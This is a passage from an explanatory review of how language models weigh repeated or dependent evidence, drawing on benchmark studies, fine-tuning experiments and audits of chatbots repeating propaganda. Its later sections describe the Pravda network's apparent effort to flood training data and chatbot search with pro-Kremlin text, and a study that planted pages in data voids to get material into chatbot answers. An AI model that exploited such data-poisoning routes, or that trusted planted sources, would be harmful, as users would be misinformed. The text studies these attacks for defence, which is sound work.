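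People also sometimes count the same trial twice. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicate publications in 6.9% of the meta-analyses it examined. In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) found that including duplicated data from trials of ondansetron, a drug for nausea and vomiting, overstated the drug's effectiveness by 23%. Trials with better results were more likely to appear twice, so the duplicates biased the estimate as well as making it look too precise.

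In *Unveiling the efficacy and safety of Erenumab*, a recent review, Haseeb, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) list 21 randomised trials, but five of the entries are papers about the same 955 STRIVE patients. They acknowledge that eight of their studies are later analyses of earlier trials. Their total of 5,212 participants doesn't count STRIVE five times, although it appears to include one Japanese trial of 261 patients twice. Listing the papers separately doesn't establish that the review double counted them in its estimates, but a model that read only the figure of 21 would count many more trials than there were.

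### Five hundred invented disputes

The clinical experiment has few cases, and its main measure is a label. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios and measured changes in the models' decisions. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. It has a trusted record of the binder's location at 10:00, followed by messages about where observers saw it at 12:00.

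Zhang and colleagues distinguish identifying a cue from being influenced by it. A cue is any feature of the evidence that bears on how much to believe it, such as a source's past accuracy. A model identifies a cue if it answers correctly when asked about it directly, for example by matching each message to the original observation it came from. The cue influences the model if changing it, while keeping the rest of the scenario the same, changes the model's choice. For independence, they measured

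influence = P(choose B | separate observations) − P(choose B | one shared observation),

where B is one of the two possible answers. If a model chose the lower cabinet 80% of the time when two messages came from separate observations, and 30% when they shared one, the influence would be 50 percentage points.

The researchers measured the influence of source history in a similar way. They presented two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, and swapped their records. The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column shows scores on questions about which observation each message came from and how clearly it identified its subject.

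| Model | Origins identified | Influence of independence | Influence of source history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 55.0 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | 18.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All five models could trace the messages almost perfectly, but they used the information very differently. GPT-6 Sol changed sides every time the sources swapped records, while Qwen3.8-27B never did, even though it identified the more accurate source 99.5% of the time. Most of these differences disappeared when a trusted record gave the binder's location at 14:00, and all five then answered correctly in at least 96.8% of cases.

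### Does GPT-6 Sol ignore independence?

The 0.7-point result is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol ignores whether reports are independent, because another cue left very little room for independence to affect its choices. The same scenarios also varied whether both sources had good or poor records, and this changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. The model must therefore have chosen B at least 94.3% of the time in one case and at most 5.7% in the other, so independence could have changed the average by no more than 5.7 points in either direction.

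A separate test in the paper's appendix is more informative. It starts with one messenger passing on one observation, then makes three changes in turn. First the messenger repeats the message, then a second messenger passes on the same observation instead, and last the second messenger passes on a separate observation. The table shows how many points each change added to the share of B answers.

| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
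|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-6 Sol therefore does respond to independence. However, repetition had made it less likely to choose B, so part of its 42.3-point rise only reversed that fall. Two messages from separate observations raised the share of B choices by about 18 points compared with a single message. Qwen3.8-27B, which had seemed equally unresponsive, also responded to a separate observation.

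A reader who counted only original observations would show no change in the first two columns and a rise in the third. GPT-5.4 came closest to this. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 27 points over the two steps that added only copies, then 27 points for a new observation. It therefore double counted substantially, even though it showed a 55-point influence in the main test.

A larger response to independence isn't always better, either. If the binder can only be in one of two cabinets, a source that is right in four cases out of eight is no better than a coin toss. Its reports have a Bayes factor of about 1, so two independent reports provide no more evidence than one. Yet the paper's figures imply that independence influenced GPT-5.4 by about 67 points even when both sources had that record, and Claude by about 74 points, twice as much as with accurate sources. Giving independence more weight when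 the sources are worse is hard to justify, even though a model might reasonably expect observers to do better than their eight earlier cases suggest.

### Restating the facts and stating the rule

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence by adding text just before the final question. One version added irrelevant material of similar length. Another restated the relevant facts, including which messages shared an observation. A third arranged those facts in a ledger. A fourth added a rule to the ledger: consider accuracy, quality, independence and timing, and do not treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent. The table shows the influence of a separate observation in each version, across all 500 scenarios.

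| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 30.0 | 65.6 | 42.6 |
| Facts restated | 14.4 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Ledger | 36.2 | 54.2 | 25.4 |
| Ledger and rule | 58.2 | 73.4 | 44.8 |

Restating the facts made all three models less responsive to independence. In the two larger models, it also raised the influence of source history, from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. These two models may have responded less to independence because source history competed more strongly with it, but this can't explain the drop in the smaller model, which hardly responded to source history in any version.

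Adding the rule to the ledger raised the influence of independence by 19–22 points in every model. But for Qwen3.6-27B, the final figure was only 2.2 points higher than with irrelevant material, so this test gives little evidence that the rule's content caused the increase. The evidence is stronger in the main set of scenarios, where independence had 10–17 points more influence with the rule than with irrelevant text in all three models. With the rule, the influence of source history also rose sharply, to about 65 points, in both larger models but stayed below 1 point in the smaller one.

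### Why a model might not use what it recognises

The wording of the tasks could explain much of GPT-5.5's behaviour. The recognition prompt included the rule that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same trial isn't independent. The ordinary weighing prompt defined its labels and scores but did not define independent corroboration. GPT-5.5's errors stopped when a prompt supplied the rule. Without it, the model may have counted a separate publication as independent corroboration. If so, it recognised how the papers were related but interpreted the flag differently from the researchers.

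This explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because the model kept making the error after receiving the rule. The explanation also doesn't account for the results of Zhang and colleagues, who measured influence by asking models which answer the evidence supported better, not by asking them to label evidence as independent. A model could apply its knowledge of shared observations to that question without knowing any special definition.

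Competing cues explain why a model may seem to ignore something it uses elsewhere, as with GPT-6 Sol. They explain Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour less fully. In the main scenarios, independence, source accuracy and observation quality each changed its choices by less than a point, so none was overriding the others.

Models may also fail to apply knowledge unless something prompts them to. The rule's effect on the larger Qwen models is consistent with this, as is a result from theory-of-mind research. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave models short stories and asked what a character knew or believed, then what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge and belief correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Reminding it of the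 character's state of mind raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and the gap was small or reversed on some other tests. A reminder can also supply part of the reasoning. So can a rule about shared trials, because it states both that the relationship matters and what to do about it.

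A cleaner test would define independence identically in both tasks, then compare how much a same-trial paper and an independent trial changed the model's confidence in the claim. If the same-trial paper then raised GPT-5.5's confidence only slightly, the wording probably caused its errors. If the two papers still raised its confidence equally, the model would be failing to use a distinction it could recognise and define.

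## Six reports from two sources: testing models against the exact answer

GPT-5.5 was wrong to label the second STRIVE paper as independent, but there is no agreed figure for how much that paper should have raised the model's confidence. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing cases in which a short calculation gives the right probability. Each prompt states how much the reports share sources, from not at all to pure copying.

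### Three transcripts of one log

Each case concerns a yes-or-no fact. Two sources each take a reading of it, and each then issues three reports, any of which may misstate the reading. For example, two harbour logs might record whether a ferry left before noon, with three careless clerks copying each log. Errors in the two logs are independent, and so are the clerks' copying errors.

A single report is right 65% of the time at every setting, but the errors can come from the log, the clerks, or both. The dependence δ (delta) is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the log is always right and each clerk errs 35% of the time, so the reports' errors are independent even though the clerks share a log. At δ = 1, the log is right 65% of the time and the clerks never err, so the second and third transcripts add no information. At δ = 0.3, the log is right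 74.9% of the time and each clerk misstates it 19.9% of the time.

Suppose δ is 0.3, both answers start out equally likely, and all three clerks for one log write "before noon". If the ferry did leave before noon, the chance of this is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387.

The left-hand term is the chance that the log is right and all three clerks copy it correctly. The right-hand term is the chance that the log is wrong and all three miscopy it. If the ferry left later, 0.749 and 0.251 swap and the total is 0.135. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, and the probability that the ferry left before noon is 0.74.

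One report alone has a Bayes factor of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The three agreeing reports are worth w single reports, where

(0.65/0.35)ʷ = 2.87,

which gives w = 1.702. The table shows the same calculation for the four levels of dependence in the experiment.

| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability if one source's three agree | Probability if all six agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.865 | 0.976 |
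| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.741 | 0.892 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.688 | 0.829 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.775 |

Adding more clerks would raise the probability only a little. At δ = 0.3, no number of agreeing transcripts from one log could raise it above 0.749, because that is how often the log itself is right. The effective-number formula Bara used gives slightly higher values, 1.875 and 1.364, at the two middle levels because it assumes errors follow a bell curve.

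If a source's reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report at any δ below 1, because the dissenting report cancels one of the other two. Dependence therefore reduces the weight of a source's reports when they agree, but not when they split.

### What the models answered unaided

Shao and colleagues built 2,976 such cases, 744 at each level of dependence, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The prompt gave the starting probability, the error rates, δ and the source of every report. Four commercial models each replied with a probability: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, answered a slightly different version of the prompt. The table shows the weight each model's answers implied for three agreeing reports, measured in single reports.

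| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Opus | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Haiku | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

Opus and Sol were almost perfect. Opus came within 0.001 of the right probability in 2,974 cases and Sol in 2,975. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of δ, and the most when they were pure copies (δ = 1). Its value there, 2.914, implies a probability of about 86% when one source's three reports agree, instead of the correct 65%. Gemma's value implies about 97%.

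Luna made the opposite mistake, returning the starting probability unchanged in just over half the cases. It also gave independent reports too little weight, so its low value at δ = 1 is not evidence that it recognised copies.

These values are averages from a fitted formula, which describes Opus and Sol almost exactly but the other models only roughly. Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of whether the commercial models gave agreeing sources relatively less weight as dependence rose. The average effect across the four models was clearly positive but came mainly from Opus and Sol. The results for Haiku and Luna were each compatible with no adjustment.

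The models' results probably differed in part because some models did more working than others. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off. All four could write out a calculation in their replies, but Luna's replies averaged only 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), little more than the answer itself. Haiku's averaged 189. In a later run on 998 of the cases, a request not to show any reasoning cut Haiku's replies to about 15 tokens and its near-exact answers from 375 to 75. Sol, which could still reason before replying, remained almost exact.

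### The cost of counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as 65% reliable and ignore that source's other two reports. All six reports stayed in the prompt.

In one sample prompt, δ was 0.3 and the starting probability was 50%. One source's three reports all favoured "yes", while the other's split two to one in favour. Together, the six reports counted as 2.702 independent reports for "yes", so the right answer was 84%. Treating all six as independent would give 92%, and counting only each source's first report would give 78%. If the dissenting report had arrived first from its source, the first-report rule would have given 50%.

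Shao and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference between a model's answer and the correct probability. The table shows this error first without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Sol | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
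| Haiku | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.036 → 0.033 | 0.028 → 0.024 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.097 → 0.019 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.025 → 0.050 | 0.029 → 0.030 | 0.042 → 0.029 | 0.084 → 0.041 |

The instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they followed it in every case, replacing the right answers they had already been giving with worse ones. A squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. If the two models had used their answers to choose "yes" or "no", the instruction would have raised their error rate at δ = 0 by about 7 percentage points.

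When all six reports agree and the starting probability is 50%, the rule always gives 77.5%. That is the right answer at δ = 1, but at δ = 0 the right answer is 97.6%. Following the rule helped Haiku at δ = 1 because its unaided answers there were far too confident. At δ = 0, the rule's error was about three times Haiku's unaided error, so following it made Haiku's answers less accurate.

At δ = 0, the instruction moved Luna's answers somewhat closer to the correct ones, even though Luna mostly failed to follow it. The rule's answer differed from the starting probability in 415 cases at that level, and Luna matched the rule in only one of them. Luna's changes at the other levels could be due to chance. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, the reverse of their ranking by how much the instruction helped at δ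 = 0.

The rule discards each source's second and third reports even when they add evidence. It also uses the earliest report to represent a source whose reports disagree, although that report is in the minority a third of the time. Counting each source's majority view once would avoid the second problem. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error that each rule would produce if a model followed it perfectly.

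| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all six reports as independent | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Count each source's majority view | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Double counting is therefore less harmful than the earliest-report rule when dependence is weak, and more harmful when dependence is strong. The majority rule beats the earliest-report rule at every level below full dependence, but Shao and colleagues did not try it on models. The majority rule would also be harder to exploit, because under the earliest-report rule, whoever controls the order of reports can choose which one counts.

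They also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing, that the contribution of other reports depends on how they arose, and that both overcounting and undercounting are mistakes. It never raised a commercial model's error by more than about 0.0002, but it also helped little. At δ = 1 it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

A developer can test such an instruction on real questions without knowing the right probabilities, as long as the true answers eventually become known. Let q be the model's answer, b the right probability given the evidence, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average value of (q − Y)² is then

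b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

The left-hand term is uncertainty that no answer could remove, and it is the same with and without the instruction. If the developer scores both sets of answers against the outcomes and subtracts one score from the other, that term cancels, and the difference estimates how much the instruction helps or hurts.

### Dependence described in words

Few real documents include a correlation coefficient. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld δ and the error rates of the logs and clerks, and instead described the dependence as "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high". The prompts still included the starting probability and the 65% reliability of each report.

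With the full numbers, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the right answer in all 998 cases. With only a description, Opus matched the same answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Many of these matches were probably easy, because in about 276 of the cases the two sources' reports cancelled out, so the right answer was the starting probability at any level of dependence.

These lower counts don't mean that the models reasoned badly, because "moderate" could describe many values of δ and no reader could have recovered the exact figure. The models' average weights were still sensible. Opus's answers implied that three agreeing reports were worth 1.86 single reports under "moderate" dependence and 1.36 under "high". Sol's implied 1.71 and 1.23. Haiku's figure barely changed, from 2.28 to 2.20, so it may not have been using the description at all.

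The follow-up was exploratory, and Opus and Haiku also ran through a different online service. It is still the part of the study closest to ordinary use, where a user might mention that two articles "rely heavily on the same press release". But the prompt identified the source of every report and described the strength of the connection, so the models didn't have to work out either.

### Why grouping mattered in one study and hardly at all in another

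Shao and colleagues also listed the six reports under two source headings instead of in order of arrival. This grouping reduced the four commercial models' average squared error by less than 0.002 at every level of dependence. In a preregistered comparison, they found no difference between the effects of grouping at δ = 0 and δ = 1.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* found much larger effects, about 9 to 33 percentage points, from splitting one source's text into four records or merging four sources' text into one record.

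Shao and colleagues only rearranged six separate reports that already had source labels, so their headings added no new information. The record experiment instead varied how many records contained the text, and a model with no other information about sources could reasonably treat four records as four contributions. The additional headings and separators also caused part of this experiment's effect.

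They also measured different outcomes. The record experiment measured how strongly a model favoured one of two answers to a disputed question. Such a question has no exact correct probability, so a 20-point shift in that preference is evidence that presentation matters, but we can't tell from it whether the model ended up closer to the truth.

The choice of models probably matters at least as much. Opus and Sol had no errors for headings to correct, and the effects on the other two commercial models were small and partly cancelled out. At δ = 0.3, headings made Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better. Headings had much larger effects on the open models. At δ = 1, they cut Qwen2.5's squared error from 0.097 to 0.062 but nearly doubled Gemma 3's, from 0.084 to 0.166. The near-zero average across the four commercial models therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models.

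The record paper, which used small open models, also found that an explicit rule often failed. The researchers put four copies of a passage in the prompt, labelled the records that belonged together, and told the models to count each group once. Across four models and two sets of questions, the rule reduced the copies' influence by at least 5 points in only three of the eight combinations. The rule helped Mistral-7B most, but it removed only 10 or 11 of the 37–49 points that copying had added to the passage's influence. For Qwen3-4B, the rule helped on one set of questions and made copying more influential on the other.

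A further test suggests why. Three of the models had trouble both counting the sources and using the count. The researchers gave them a map from records to their origins and asked which of two answers had more separate origins behind it. The models were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing. When a summary stated the count directly, as two origins against one, the two Qwen models were right at least 98.9% of the time and Phi-4-mini 75%. But when the same summary accompanied the original factual question, the models followed it only 53–57% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored it.

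Software can do the grouping instead, but it needs to keep what each report adds. When the researchers expanded a record from one passage to four from the same document, its influence rose by 3–30 points. Some of that increase may come from length alone, but a program that keeps only one passage per source would risk the same kind of loss as the earliest-report rule.

Merging records isn't reliable either. In a test with invented products, four separate sources had 41 points more influence on Qwen3-8B as four records than as one when the records appeared in one order, and 50 points less when the order was reversed. These effects nearly cancel, giving an average of −4 points.

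### Training models towards the right answer

A developer who can calculate the right probability can also train a model on it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tried this on a flight recommendation task. Training on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian calculation made the model's behaviour nearly Bayesian, but training on the true answers did not. This is probably because a true answer shows only which option was right, while a calculated probability also shows how strongly the evidence supported it.

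*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to repeated reports, using Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. In one example, a valve has a 65% chance of being open. Ava, whose past measurements were right eight times out of ten, checks it and records "open". Cleo then reads Ava's report and records "open" without checking.

The right answer after Ava's report is 85%, and it stays at 85% after Cleo's. If Ben, who had been right five times out of six, made his own measurement and also found the valve open, the probability would rise to 94%. (The calculation treats both Ava and Ben as 75% reliable. It starts by assuming that any level of reliability is equally likely, and their short records shift that assumption only partway.)

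Huang and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same 4,000 families of related cases. One version was trained only on the correct probabilities for seven cases in each family. The other was also trained to keep its answer the same when somebody merely relayed a report, and to give a new observation the same effect whether or not relays came before it.

The researchers then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's latest answer. The simpler version's log-odds drifted by an average of 1.0 for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi, while the fuller version's drifted by only about 0.1. In the valve example, a drift of 1.0 towards "open" would raise the probability from 85% to 94%, as if Ben had made his measurement, and a drift of 0.1 would raise it to 86%.

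A model could also resist relays by ignoring all new reports. To check, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of cases with the same author and result, where the last report was a relay in one case and a new measurement in the other. They scored the difference between a model's two answers on a scale where 0 means no distinction and 1 means the right distinction on average. The simpler versions scored 0.03 and 0.07, and the fuller versions scored 0.78 and 0.77. The fuller versions also responded to new observations about as accurately as before, so they were not simply ignoring new reports.

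The comparison exaggerates the fuller method's advantage. The simpler version's seven training cases included no relays, so it had no examples showing that relays add nothing. A fairer test would train both versions on the same cases and vary only whether the training compared those cases. The results still show that a small model can learn the distinction, which is useful given how poorly small models followed a written rule in the record experiment.

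The learning carried over well to longer chains of relays, new wording and new subjects, but poorly to unfamiliar numbers. When the starting probabilities and track records differed from those in training, the fuller method reduced errors in responding to new evidence by only 11–14%, and its probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than the simpler version's. The models may have learned how to treat a relay without fully learning how to weigh an observation.

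The prompts stated who had read whose report and who had measured for themselves. A simple program with no language model could calculate the right answer from each of the 16,800 prompts the researchers checked. Shao and colleagues' prompts were similarly complete. Both studies therefore tested whether models can use a correct account of which reports depend on others, not whether they can work out that account from ordinary documents. Huang and colleagues point out that a mistaken account causes errors in both directions, since labelling a relayed report as a measurement counts evidence twice, and labelling a measurement as a relayed report discards evidence.

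The record paper made a small attempt to recover the account from text. Its researchers took sets of four short product texts, half of them written from a single marketing brief and half from separate sources. Two methods that looked for matching words failed to group any of the texts from a single brief, while a filter that compared meanings sorted every set correctly. Bara's filter also compared meanings, but the explanations it compared left out what each report claimed. The product texts repeated the brief's three facts, which gave the record paper's filter something to match. The researchers describe the result as only a sanity check. Two reporters who separately confirmed those facts would also repeat them, so the filter could easily count their reports as one.

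## Propaganda networks and planted posts: tests on public chatbots

Shao and colleagues could state exactly how their reports depended on one another. Someone who tests a public chatbot usually sees only a question, an answer and a few links, and has to infer why the chatbot repeated a false claim. The chatbot may have found the claim on many sites and taken their agreement as support. It may have found one page and nothing to contradict it, or its search system may have ranked a poor page above better ones. A false answer is evidence about how the model weighs repetition only if the number of copies affected the answer.

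### The Pravda network

Pravda, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 66 a day for each site. The network takes its articles from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Danshyna's *Don't ask ChatGPT* reports that the French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

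The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 of the network's newer domains and subdomains and found largely identical, automated pages. A story on fifty of these sites is therefore no better supported than the same story on one.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network appears to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text. It based this mainly on how poorly the network seems to be designed for people. Re: Russia notes that the sites have no search function, that scrolling often fails, and that 67 linked Telegram channels average 43 subscribers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the network is almost certainly meant to influence models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives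 "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Most of this evidence is indirect. A contractor paid by the article might also produce shoddy sites that nobody reads, and Dougan had an interest in making the strategy sound powerful. Resilience Media reports that the American Sunlight Project itself lists influencing models as only one of three likely motives. Another is to saturate the internet with pro-Russian content.

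Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes another suspected case besides Pravda. An advertising firm used Israeli government money to create a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports in nine days, reportedly to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments.

Pravda's articles have at least reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text. DFRLab found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release holds about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up about one item in 50,000. Their share of the text on a narrow subject, such as an alleged laboratory in Armenia, could be far higher.

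It is harder to establish whether models absorb these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B with older propaganda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab did not test whether the model would endorse the claim about the laboratories as well as recite it.

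### NewsGuard's audit and the gaps in coverage

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the best-known test of Pravda's influence. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the stories in about 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

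Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard's audit exaggerated the problem. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring scheme, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation.

They also ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. But about a third of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda presented it as one side of conflicting reports, which gave it more credibility than it deserved.

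Alyukov and colleagues think the citations are mainly due to data voids, which are subjects where a search finds little or no reliable coverage. Three of their prompts concerned false claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and ten concerned narrow claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard. The chatbots cited Pravda in 34 of the 320 answers to the narrow prompts (about 11%) and in none of the 96 answers to the others. The researchers reason that if flooding worked in general, Pravda should also have appeared in answers about well-covered subjects.

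This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but it does not rule out an effect of flooding. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so they may partly reflect how one product searches. Text in the training data could also influence an answer without producing a link. Both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure subjects. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in this way. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues varied how many Pravda sites carried a claim, so neither test measured how chatbots weigh repetition.

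A single web page can be enough to get planted material into a chatbot's answers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. Material from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of responses overall and in 42% when the page was on one of the more visible sites. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited the material included a warning. Asking sceptically helped only slightly.

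These figures measure how often the page appeared, whether or not a chatbot endorsed it. They show that a false claim can reach users without being repeated if no competing page exists. So a Pravda story in a chatbot's answer is not evidence that the other 149 sites contributed anything.

A lack of coverage by reliable outlets should affect how much a chatbot believes a claim. Suppose a reader finds one page making a claim, considers it 50% likely, and then learns that no reliable outlet mentions it. If such outlets would report a true event of that kind 95% of the time and never report a false one, the probability drops to about 5%. If they would report a true one only 10% of the time, it drops only to about 47%. A chatbot's uncertainty about an obscure land deal is therefore more excusable than its belief in an unreported bombing of a famous building.

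### Fifteen false stories in the summer of 2026

Access to web search has made chatbots more willing to answer, including when they are wrong. A later NewsGuard audit, described by The Decoder, found that the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals explains only part of the increase.

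A newer test gave more encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and compared the answers with results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

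The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 48% that NewsGuard found in 2025, because the stories, questions, chatbots and scoring all differed. Chatbots may well have improved, but the two results don't establish that. Google also objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

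NPR found that chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than search results did. The scoring favoured the search engines, since a results page passed if it contained even one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, although they debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

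NPR did not establish why the summaries did worse than the chatbots. Chatbots more often added useful caveats to a misleading answer, while summaries tended to have none. Chatbots also sometimes examined where a claim came from, which a short summary may leave little room for. The summaries didn't all answer the same questions. Bing's appeared for fewer than 15 of the 30, so its poor result rests on few answers. The overall average also depends on which products NPR included.

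Two chatbots' answers about a petition show how much tracing a source can matter. Chinese state media claimed that an enormous number of people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It had apparently treated many reports as coming from one source. In a separate test by NewsGuard, Copilot supported the petition claim by citing AmigoNews. According to Viginum, Chinese state media employees run AmigoNews and 12 other fake news sites.

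The other story was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had amplified the video. Meta AI's answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The answer traced the reports to a single source but named the wrong one, which made them look more reliable than they were.

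Each of the 15 stories had appeared on many sites, so this test comes closer than the others to showing how chatbots handle repeated claims in practice. But it had no comparison stories that only one site had carried. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, or they may have dominated the results because little else covered the story. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has the same ambiguity. It found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse, two conditions that tend to occur together.

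### Before and after a fact check

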